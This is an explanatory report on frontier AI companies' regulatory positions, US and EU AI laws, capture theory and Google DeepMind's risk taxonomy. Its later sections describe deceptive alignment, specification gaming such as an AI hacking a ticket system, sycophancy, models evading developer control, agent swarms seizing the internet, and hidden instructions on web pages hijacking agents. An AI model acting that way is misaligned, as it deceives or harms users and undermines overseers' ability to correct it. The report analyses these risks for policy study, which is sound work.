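# Frontier AI companies' public policy positions and the threat models behind them

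## The companies, their policy work and the laws at issue

Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People at four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. All four also press governments for particular rules, or for relief from them. A threat model, a term from computer security, is an account of how a catastrophe would happen (who or what would cause it, by what steps, and how soon). A company's policy position may rest on its threat model, but it may also rest on other factors, such as what the company sells and who its competitors are.

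In 2023 leaders from these companies signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it on 30 May. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three chief executives of AI laboratories among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The names under the *Statement on AI Risk* itself also include two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Yuhuai Wu, and a senior vice-president of Google, James Manyika. The press release does not name Elon Musk, who leads xAI.

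The Center kept the statement short to make it easier for people to raise severe risks in public. As a result, the sentence contains no mechanism, date or remedy. Someone could sign it and then favour a licensing agency, a treaty or no new law at all.

### The four companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research. Since October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Such a company has a duty to advance a stated mission and to consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The Foundation appoints the Group's whole board and can replace directors at any time, though it held only 26% of the shares when the new structure took effect. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other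 investors held the rest. Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models. Altman, company president Greg Brockman, and Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, usually speak for OpenAI on policy.

Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion before costs, Anthropic (2026) reported, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a concurrent private sale. The buyers included Google, which competes with Anthropic, Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the industry uses. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, largely to businesses and software developers.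 Its prospectus shows $33.2 billion of revenue over nine months and $900.9 billion of committed spending on infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is its main voice on policy.

Google DeepMind is a laboratory within Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a listed company that earns most of its money from advertising. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another in-house laboratory, in 2023. Hassabis speaks and writes about the dangers of advanced AI, but Google's policy staff, who also handle policy on search, cloud computing and YouTube, write the comments sent to governments, so a warning from the laboratory is not necessarily the corporation's position.

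Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. xAI makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX raises record-breaking $75B*. By October its AI revenue had overtaken revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet service, according to Prior (2026), in *SpaceX Posts Record $14.6B Quarter As AI Revenue Eclipses Starlink*. Musk speaks for xAI on policy, often in posts on the social network X. He has more control over his company than any other executive discussed here, with 84% of the votes in SpaceX, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

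### How a company takes a position

Some ways of taking a position commit a company more firmly than others. Executives testify before legislatures, as Altman did before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Testimony is public, but much of it consists of answers to legislators' questions.

The same is true of consultation responses, the written comments that governments invite before they settle a policy. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied. Just Security, a law and policy journal, sorted the replies from companies and other organisations into seven themes, one of which was security and safety. The others included energy supply, export controls, government purchasing and copyright. When an administration asks how to keep a technological lead, respondents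 will mostly answer that question, so a company's silence on extinction in its reply is weak evidence about what its leaders believe.

A company's position on a named bill is harder to keep vague, because anyone can read the bill. Companies endorse bills, oppose them, or take a middle position, "oppose unless amended". The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups took that last position on the state's SB 53 in July 2025, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These associations lobby for many members at once. A company can belong to one that opposes a bill without its own name appearing on the association's letter, but membership alone does not prove that the company agrees with the letter.

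Executives also publish essays, which is where the catastrophe scenarios tend to appear at length. The requests to government are often in other documents, such as the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published on 3 June. Companies have not always connected the two, so readers usually have to compare them to see whether a request follows from a scenario.

In the United States, companies can also fund election spending by giving to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Their investors and executives can give too. An executive's personal gift is not strictly a corporate act, but legislators may learn as much from it as from a corporate one.

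### The rules in dispute

Most of the laws at issue apply only when the arithmetic used to train a model exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take just under four months to reach it. The three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

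The main attraction of a computation threshold is that a developer can work out before training roughly how much computation it will use, and so whether the law will apply. But computation measures the size of the effort and only indirectly the danger of the resulting model. In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators conceded this limitation, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk.

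Licensing, the strictest of the ideas, would require a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. None of the state laws goes that far. The bill that came closest, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build the means to shut a model down completely before training started. From 2026, it would also have required a yearly outside audit. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably serious harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing an agency's approval in advance, but the state's attorney general could have sued.

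Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and put stringent standards on even the basic functions of a large system (quoted in Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It is a transparency law that requires developers to disclose how they handle risk but leaves the decision to release a model to them. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not set a limit on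 acceptable risk. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new duty and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk amounts to a small threat model in statute. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

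- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Help with a weapon is misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system against its developer's intent. A model that evades control could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop it. New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same list.

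New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely in other respects too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended, final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk lists three notable differences from California's law: developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, and the New York act does not protect whistleblowers.

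Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This is a form of third-party testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model or its developer's safety claims. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and examines its internal controls. The Act does not require anyone to test the model itself for dangerous abilities, so a company that faithfully followed a weak safety plan might still pass.

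The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI described its agreement with CAISI as voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of those models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies may decline to sign the code, but the Act still binds them.

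Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would affect all the American state laws at once. Congress could replace them with a national standard or with nothing, so a company's support for "preemption" is hard to interpret without knowing what would come with it. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 is a different instrument. Its directives, which include potential lawsuits against states, aim to check what the order describes as the most onerous state AI laws. California and New York have taken a milder approach, under which their officials may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own. No such federal standard existed when Davis Polk reviewed the New York law.

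Export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, or access to them, to buyers abroad. In the American debate, that mainly means buyers in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls, which restrict who can train a powerful model but don't set safety requirements for American developers' own models.

### Turning points since 2023

- 16 May 2023: Altman testifies on AI rules before a US Senate subcommittee.
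- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 15 March 2025: Comments close on the White House's AI Action Plan.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces its new corporate structure.
- December 2025: Trump issues Executive Order 14365, and about a week later Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- June 2026: SpaceX, with xAI inside it, sells shares to the public.
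- 6 July 2026: Pritzker signs SB 315.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq.

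## What it means for a policy position to follow from a threat model

The 2023 extinction statement does not say how AI might kill everyone. To argue from that risk to a particular law, a company has to explain how it could happen and also defend several claims about the law itself.

### What counts as a threat model

A threat model in computer security always includes an attacker. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack on and the defence of something such as an application or a computer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also includes an attacker in threat modelling, which it treats as a branch of risk modelling. Risk modelling means tracing the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk) to a harm, and estimating how likely and how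 severe that harm would be.

Researchers who worry about AI systems with unintended aims use the term more widely. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah, a DeepMind researcher speaking personally, defined a threat model as the combination of a development model, which describes how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to an existential catastrophe. Shah thought that familiar examples had only one of the two. An AI that single-mindedly maximises some quantity might well seize power and resources, but nobody could say whether real training methods would produce such an AI. People could see how to build language models, but had no clear account of how they would lead to catastrophe. A legislator needs a development model to know whom to regulate and a risk model to know what to require of them.

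Amodei gave a fuller version in September 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports his warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The warning includes a cause, a method, a time frame and a harm, and a critic can dispute each separately.

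A probability of doom, or p(doom), offers much less to dispute. It is a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of around 20% from Musk, 10% to 25% from Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". They also define doom differently, with some meaning extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Musk's figure falls within Amodei's range, but we can't deduce from that any rule that either of them would support.

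One can also hold a threat model without estimating how probable the threat is. In DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, members of the lab's safety team asked which route would be most likely if misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe. They settled on a system that learns an unintended goal, seeks power to pursue it and deceives the people training it. They noted that their question was independent of how probable such a catastrophe was.

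A timeline forecast gives dates by which AI will reach certain abilities. A threat model needs some of these dates, because they determine which rules could arrive soon enough to help, but it also needs an account of what would go wrong once AI had an ability such as superhuman programming. A list of hazards is also incomplete as a threat model. An AI model's high score on a virology test is a hazard, but a threat model also has to cover who would use the ability, against what, and how often they would succeed. Touzet and colleagues complain that published risk estimates mostly stop at measurements like the test score.

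### From a scenario to a rule

Suppose a company fears that an amateur will use AI to make a pandemic virus, and it asks for a law under which nobody may release a powerful model without a licence. The request follows from the fear if five premises hold:

1. **Likelihood.** The scenario is likely enough to matter.
2. **Causal step.** It runs through a particular step, in this case the release of a model that will coach the amateur.
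3. **Blocking.** The rule blocks that step.
4. **Enforcement.** The authorities can enforce the rule in time.
5. **Cost.** The costs of the rule are acceptable.

Teachers of competitive debating have long used a similar checklist. *Universalism in Policy Debate* (Harpine, 2009) takes one version from a textbook by Ziegelmueller and Kay, who ask an advocate to address jurisdiction, ill, blame, cure and cost. A checklist for AI should list enforcement separately, because a cure that would work on paper may arrive two generations of models too late. Harpine objects that such checklists leave open *whose* advantages count. The cost premise has the same weakness, since a company may find a rule's costs acceptable if other people bear them.

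The causal step is often hard to identify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's warning that the path to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and involves many elements outside the AI model. For example, an amateur with perfect instructions still needs equipment, materials and practice. If the hard part is buying the DNA, licensing AI models targets the wrong step, and regulating DNA suppliers would reduce the risk more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps causal pathways so that risk managers can match measures to specific steps.

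Even a rule that targets the right step in the threat model may be avoidable. For example, a licence requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 operations does not cover a smaller model that gives the same advice as a larger one.

Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, with the threat of heavy fines. Without that enforcement, Karpf expected evaluators either to be outmatched or to end up applying for jobs at the company. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincerely worried but argues that the plan would fail anyway.

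Likelihood and cost have to be judged together, because a remote danger can justify a cheap rule and not an expensive one. In its simplest form the whole argument is an inequality:

p × b × e × L > C

Here p is the chance that the catastrophe happens through the step in question, b is the share of that chance that a working rule would remove, e is the chance that the authorities get the rule working in time, L is the loss from the catastrophe, and C is the cost of the rule.

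Two companies can share a threat model and still reach opposite positions on a policy. In an invented example, companies A and B both put p at 2%, b at one half and L at $10 trillion, and both expect a licensing system to cost $20 billion. Company A thinks the government has an even chance of having the system ready in time. Licensing is then worth $50 billion, so A should support it. Company B puts the chance at 5% because of how it has seen governments handle software purchases. The same system is then worth only $5 billion, so B should oppose it and look for a measure that an existing agency could carry out next month. An outsider who saw only the two positions would probably conclude, wrongly, that A was worried about the threat and B was not.

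Agreement between companies can also mislead. A company that fears terrorists and one that fears runaway AI systems might both support mandatory testing but disagree about what to test for.

### The commercial explanation

Another explanation for why companies ask for regulation doesn't depend on a threat of catastrophe. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry could ask the state for cash, but cash attracts newcomers who want a share, so control over who may enter the business is often worth more. Stigler observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

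Stigler's best example is state limits on the size and weight of trucks. By the early 1930s, trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every American state had such limits. They had a respectable purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, and only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and therefore competed with the trains, even though the same load does the same damage to the road in both cases. Comparing the states, Stigler found tighter limits where railway hauls were short, and so more exposed to competition from trucks, and looser limits where farms had many trucks. Limits were also looser where the roads were good, as they would be if the only aim were to protect the roads.

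This is usually called regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. Capture can happen when a legislature writes a rule or later, when an agency applies it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that encourage it: rapid innovation, a regulator that knows less than the firms do, and a concentration of resources. AI meets all of them. Officials who know they lack expertise go to the people who have it, and in AI many of those people work for the companies. Researchers have begun to look for capture in AI policy, including Wei and colleagues in a 2024 study cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).

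Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong, and an essay in ProMarket lists this overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the claim. For example, requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective may well do good on balance, but it still favours large established firms, which can afford the expense more easily than small innovators.

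Capture usually benefits an industry as a whole, but a single firm can also use regulation against its competitors, even when the regulation raises its own costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when this is profitable. One of their examples is an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for smaller firms, which relied on labour, than for the dominant firms, which relied on machines. The case came from American mining, according to Hviid and Olczak in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agreement added $1 a ton to the large firms' costs and $3 to the small firms', and that the price then rose by $2. A large firm would be $1 a ton better off, even though it could truthfully say that its wage bill had gone up.

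In Salop and Scheffman's model, the dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost, which is most likely when buyers cannot easily cut back. Salop and Scheffman mention compulsory product standards as one way to bring this about, since a standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. An AI company that already runs a large testing department could benefit in this way from a law that requires every company to test.

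Such laws also need a respectable public justification. Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because they close the competition for a day. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle has since applied the idea to AI regulation in an article listed on Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page.

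In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rejected the accusation within days (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Profit can explain a company's opposition to rules at least as easily as its support for them, because compliance costs money and delay may cost more. If the commercial explanation fits both the company that asks for a licensing law and the company that fights it, it can't predict which position a company will take. To make the explanation useful, an analyst has to specify which firms a rule would hurt, and by how much, before looking at who supports it.

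In Yandle's account, the Baptists who supported a regulation on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from it were different people. At an AI company, the two roles may belong to colleagues or to one person. Karpf sees Amodei roughly this way, as someone whose concern is genuine and whose proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic.

A rule can be good even if the people who asked for it stand to gain. If Sunday drinking did harm, Sunday closing laws may have done some good, whoever made money from them, and a bootlegger could have made the best argument for them. The five premises are claims about the world, and outsiders can check most of them without knowing why a company raised them. Likelihood is harder to check, because outsiders often depend on what a company tells them about models they cannot inspect. A company's financial interest is a good reason to want a second source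 on likelihood.

### Other reasons for a position

Companies also ask for what they think they can get. In October 2026 Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that a draft bill the company had shown to congressional offices left out some things Anthropic would eventually like to see in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to have become policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but argued that a draft is still a request and that this one suggested Anthropic would settle for a bad compromise. A modest bill is therefore decent evidence of what a company will accept, but poor evidence that it thinks the risks are small.

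Staff can also apply pressure, since frontier researchers are hard to replace and some of them are frightened. Trent recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, days before Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. The timing is consistent with staff pressure but doesn't establish it, since Amodei and Coxon may have been reacting to the same evidence.

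Public opinion gives companies a reason to seem responsible, and a company that sees voters turning against it may ask for a mild law before legislators write a harsh one. A company that expects lawsuits may also ask for a law, one with definite duties, so that it can point to its compliance in court. Neither motive requires a company's leaders to believe in a catastrophe or to expect an advantage over competitors.

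### Four tests of motive

**Does the position cost the company money?** CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down or broke its promise. A warning about extinction doesn't meet that standard unless the company has attached a commitment to it. The mining example shows that the cost should be measured net of any benefit to the company. A company that spends $50 million complying with a rule has made no net sacrifice if the rule takes a competitor's best product off the market.

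One way to test whether a company's position follows from its threat model is to see whether the position changes when the evidence of danger changes or when the business changes. Often both change at once, because a more capable model is more dangerous and also sells better. Cases where only one changes are more informative, such as an alarming test result in a quiet quarter for the business, or a large new contract in a month with no safety news.

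**Do the policy's details match the threat scenario?** The Texas and Louisiana truck limits fail this test. Stigler also applied it to oil import quotas. The official reason for the quotas was national defence, but a tariff would have protected domestic supply more cheaply and sent the proceeds to the treasury, whereas the quotas left the profits with existing refiners. For AI policies, the relevant details are thresholds, exemptions and start dates. A mismatch may still be innocent, because legislators bargain and the company may have lost the clause it wanted.

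**Does the company do voluntarily what it asks the law to require?** This test is probably the easiest to misread. Karpf complains that Anthropic wants the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. A sincere company would do that, but so would one trying to raise its rivals' costs, so passing the test doesn't settle which kind a company is. Failing is ambiguous too, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its customers to one that doesn't. It can honestly want a law that binds everybody and still decline to go first. The test works best on measures that a company can adopt alone without losing much. For example, a company that wants a law requiring everyone to publish safety results has little excuse for not publishing its own.

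### How far a position should shift belief

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this kind of evidence. It is the probability of a behaviour if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

A company can both fear AI's risks and profit from its policy positions, so "sincere" and "greedy" make poor competing hypotheses. A better question is whether the company would keep supporting strict safety rules if they stopped being good for business. This report calls a company *committed* if it would and *opportunistic* if it would not. A committed company may still make plenty of money from its positions, and the leaders of an opportunistic one may still worry about AI's risks.

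The numbers in this example are invented. A market leader calls for licensing. Perhaps 30% of committed companies would do so in its position, and 20% of opportunistic ones would too, since licensing might keep out newcomers. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who was 50% confident that the company is committed should become 60% confident. Later, the company backs a rule that will reduce its own revenue by 5% without harming its competitors. If 20% of committed companies would do this and only 2% of opportunistic ones would, the ratio is 10, and the odds that the company is committed rise to 15 to 1, or about 94%.

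| Confidence that the company is committed (invented figures) | Reader who starts at even odds | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 20% |
| After the call for licensing | 60% | 27% |
| After the revenue-losing position as well | 94% | 79% |

The first ratio depends heavily on who is speaking. Licensing would threaten a small challenger's own business, so perhaps only 5% of opportunistic challengers would call for it. If the figure for committed companies stays at 30%, the ratio becomes 6, and the reader who started at even odds should go to 86%.

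The second ratio depends on whether the loss is separate evidence. If the market leader adopted both positions as parts of one campaign to look responsible before a share sale, an opportunistic company might accept the lost revenue for the sake of the campaign. If the probability that it would do so rises from 2% to 10%, the ratio falls to 2, and a reader who started at even odds ends at 75% instead of 94%.

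If a company never makes such a sacrifice, that is much weaker evidence about whether it is committed or opportunistic. On the original numbers, 80% of committed companies and 98% of opportunistic ones would not have backed the revenue-losing rule, so a reader who was 60% confident that the company was committed after its call for licensing should drop only to 55%.

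## Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk: Google DeepMind's four categories

Outsiders can check a company's policy against its threat model only if the company has published that model. Google DeepMind published much of its own in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause severe harm and how a developer might prevent it. The paper considers AGI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

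Google DeepMind defines severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Extinction is clearly above the threshold, but a fatal self-driving car crash is below it because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes.

For most risks, Google DeepMind's paper favors releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and then tightening the rules. It warns that premature regulation can backfire, and cites the benefits of deregulating airlines. Severe harms are different because society must prevent even the first one. For example, before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists had to rule out by calculation the possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

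### The four categories

Shah and colleagues sort risks by the kind of defence they need. Their four areas are:

- Misuse: the user intentionally instructs the AI system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent. The driver of the risk is that the user is an adversary. A hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure is an example.
- Misalignment: the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". Here the AI is the adversary. It might give confident answers that survive human checking although it knows they are wrong.
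- Mistakes: the AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. The driver is the complexity of the real world. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting any single person, model or safeguard would not have been enough to prevent the harm. The drivers are incentives, culture and the like.

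In most cases, harm is misuse if the user intends it, and misalignment if the user does not intend it but the AI system knows it is causing harm. Otherwise, the case is a mistake or a structural risk, depending on how many parties contribute and how long the harm takes to build up.

"Know" has an unusually broad meaning here. Shah and colleagues call harmful behaviour misaligned if it has an *intrinsic reason* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor in the model or its training that the model could in principle predict. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the model cannot put it into words. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, even without malice. If the harm instead has an *extrinsic reason*, one that lies in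 the model's surroundings, it is a mistake. An example is a model that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

The authors worry most about a much narrower danger, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They think this would require three things. The first is specification gaming, where a system satisfies its instructions or rewards in a way nobody intended. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that is supposed to book cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to get seats that other people already have. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. The third is enough planning ability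 to pretend to be aligned.

Shah and colleagues think the planning ability will very likely arrive, and they expect training to reward some sort of misaligned goal. They are least sure that misgeneralisation will produce undesirable *long-term* goals. Their estimates of that range from very unlikely to plausible, and they had not yet seen it happen when they wrote.

### Cases near the boundaries

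Suppose an attacker persuades a model that he is testing his own company's network, and the model helps him break into a hospital's. Shah and colleagues would class this as misuse, even though the model doesn't know it is doing harm, because they reserve mistakes for cases where the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it. The distinction is sensible because an attacker, unlike the real world, will adapt to each new defence. If the model knew the story was false and helped anyway, against its developer's intent, the case would also be misalignment. The definition of misuse works less well when the attacker isn't the user, for example when somebody hides instructions on a web page and an innocent person's AI agent follows them.

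Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. They list sycophancy under misalignment because its cause is intrinsic: human raters tended to reward answers that matched their own views. Yet it is hard to see an adversary here. The classification also depends on the developer's intent. If a company is happy for its model to flatter users because they then stay longer, the model is acting as intended and the harm no longer counts as misalignment. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) covers only "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and leaves out sycophancy. The narrower term is probably easier to use in a law about catastrophes.

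Trading agents can cause trouble together even if none of them misbehaves. If a hundred firms each ran an agent that sells when prices fall, the agents could crash the market in ten minutes. No change to one agent would have prevented the crash, so it meets the definition of a structural risk given above. But in their chapter on structural risks, Shah and colleagues add that the cause extends over a long enough period to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. A ten-minute crash doesn't fit that description. It isn't clearly a mistake either, since no single agent's outputs directly caused it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Although the crash is hard to classify, a stock exchange can respond by halting trading, which an AI developer cannot do.

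A more serious gap is wrongdoing by the developer. A chief executive who controls an AI company might order its model to help seize control of a government. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, this isn't misuse, because the developer intends it, and a model that obeys isn't misaligned for the same reason. Nobody has made a mistake, and the risk isn't structural, because changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues were aware of the danger, since they write that automation may concentrate power in the hands of those who control AI. Dragan and colleagues define misuse more loosely, as a human deliberately using an AI system for harmful purposes, which would cover the chief executive.

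This gap affects which policies seem necessary. The paper's defences against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and access limits, are measures a developer applies to other people, so they don't restrain the developer itself. Outside audits, disclosure duties and whistleblower protections might restrain it, but a reader who worked only from the four definitions would have little reason to ask for them.

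A race between companies is the standard example of a structural risk. Each company cuts back on testing because its competitors have done so, and none could end the race by stopping alone. The harm would still take the form of misuse or misalignment, when a model did something that the skipped tests would have revealed. A careful company can't fully protect the public because, as Shah and colleagues point out, an attacker blocked by one developer can switch to a less secure system from another.

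### The assumptions behind the plan

The paper rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- The current approach, which combines learning and search with growing amounts of computation and data, will continue to produce the most capable systems.
- Ability will not stop at the human level. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, and no human has ever exceeded 2882.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
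- AI may accelerate its own development.
- Progress will be approximately continuous.

The case for acceleration uses a model from the economics of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Then

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how strongly output rises with research effort, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and k is a constant. If λ/β is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With invented values of 1.2 for λ and 1 for β, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first took a year, the model would imply infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, though physical limits would intervene long before that. If λ were 0.83 and β were still 1, each doubling would take about an eighth longer than the last.

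Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for the ratio in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model overstates the speed by ignoring the computation that experiments need, and understates it by holding the number of chips fixed. This evidence supports the paper's claim that runaway acceleration is plausible, but no stronger claim. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

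Continuity means that general ability doesn't make large, sudden jumps when computation and research effort rise gradually. It doesn't limit how much progress can happen in a given time. If automated researchers did a year's work in a week, a year's progress in that week would still count as continuous.

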